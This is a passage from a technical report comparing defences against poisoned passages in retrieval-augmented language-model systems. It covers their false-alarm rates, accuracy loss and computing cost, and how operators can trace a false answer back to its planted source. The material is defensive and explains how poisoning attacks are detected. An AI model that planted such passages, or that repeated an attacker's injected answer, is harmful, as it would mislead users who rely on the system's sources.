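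The table shows how the defences affect performance on questions that nobody has attacked, except for RAGuard's retrieval figure, which comes from a corpus with poisoned passages. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of the first three defences on Natural Questions, where the undefended system scored 59.5%. Jiao and colleagues measured the times in seconds for RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and GuardRAG. Dashes mark entries without a comparable figure.

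| Defence | False alarms | Accuracy without an attack | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMTP | — | 56.5% | A gradient calculation and up to ten BERT estimates per passage |
| TrustRAG | — | 36.0% | Clustering and extra language-model steps |
| RobustRAG | Removes no passages, only rare keywords | 38.5% | 12.0 seconds, 1,476 tokens |
| ReliabilityRAG | — | — | 11.3 seconds, 1,979 tokens |
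| GuardRAG | Removed 11% of genuine passages, or 36% when true passages paraphrased one another | 90%, or 72% with the paraphrases | 7.7 seconds, 408 tokens |
| RAGuard | Relevant passage in the top five for 27.4% of questions instead of 31.8% | — | Six language-model calls instead of one, for five passages |
| TRACE | Alerts on 13% of ordinary questions, or 39% when genuine passages agreed | Unchanged, because it only raises alerts | About 1 second on two models and 9 on a third |

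GuardRAG's accuracy figures can't be compared with those above because the questions and models were different. Its drop from 90% to 72% is still informative because it occurred within one test. The researchers had added several true passages that stated the same fact in different words, as sources on a well-documented subject do. Exact copies did not cause a similar drop, because GuardRAG removes duplicates before it looks for groups.

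TrustRAG and RobustRAG lost over a third of their correct answers in tests by Kim and colleagues. For a public assistant that is rarely attacked, this loss could do more harm than the attacks. GMTP lost only three percentage points, but it is the defence that helps least against ordinary false prose.

Even a modest false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one question in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector has TRACE's balanced rates of 88% detection and 13% false alarms. For every 1,000 questions, it would raise about 130 false alarms and catch slightly less than one attack on average. An operator couldn't investigate every alert by hand, so it might be more practical to show the sources more prominently or to search again for sources that don't share the suspicious phrase.

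An operator can also reserve checks that need several language-model calls for questions where a wrong answer would be serious. Six calls may be acceptable before someone changes a payment account, but not when they ask about the canteen's opening hours. Kumar and colleagues suggest this selective use, and note that an operator who runs the model locally can process the calls as one batch, which reduces the delay but does not eliminate all the extra computation.

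### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If a false answer gets through, the operator needs to find the passage behind it, or the same text will keep affecting other users. Tran and colleagues treat this search, called traceback, as a separate stage of defence. RAGForensics starts from an answer that someone has reported as wrong and uses a language model to look for the passages responsible. TRACE doesn't need a report. In Chen and colleagues' tests on three small language models, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks and RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%, but they ran TRACE with its more sensitive settings, which also raise more false alarms.

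TRACE often recovers the attacker's intended answer too, which the operator can then search for in the rest of the corpus. With balanced settings, it recovered the answer for about 81% of attacked questions. The operator has to deal with the original page or file as well as the stored passage, or the next corpus update may bring the false text back.
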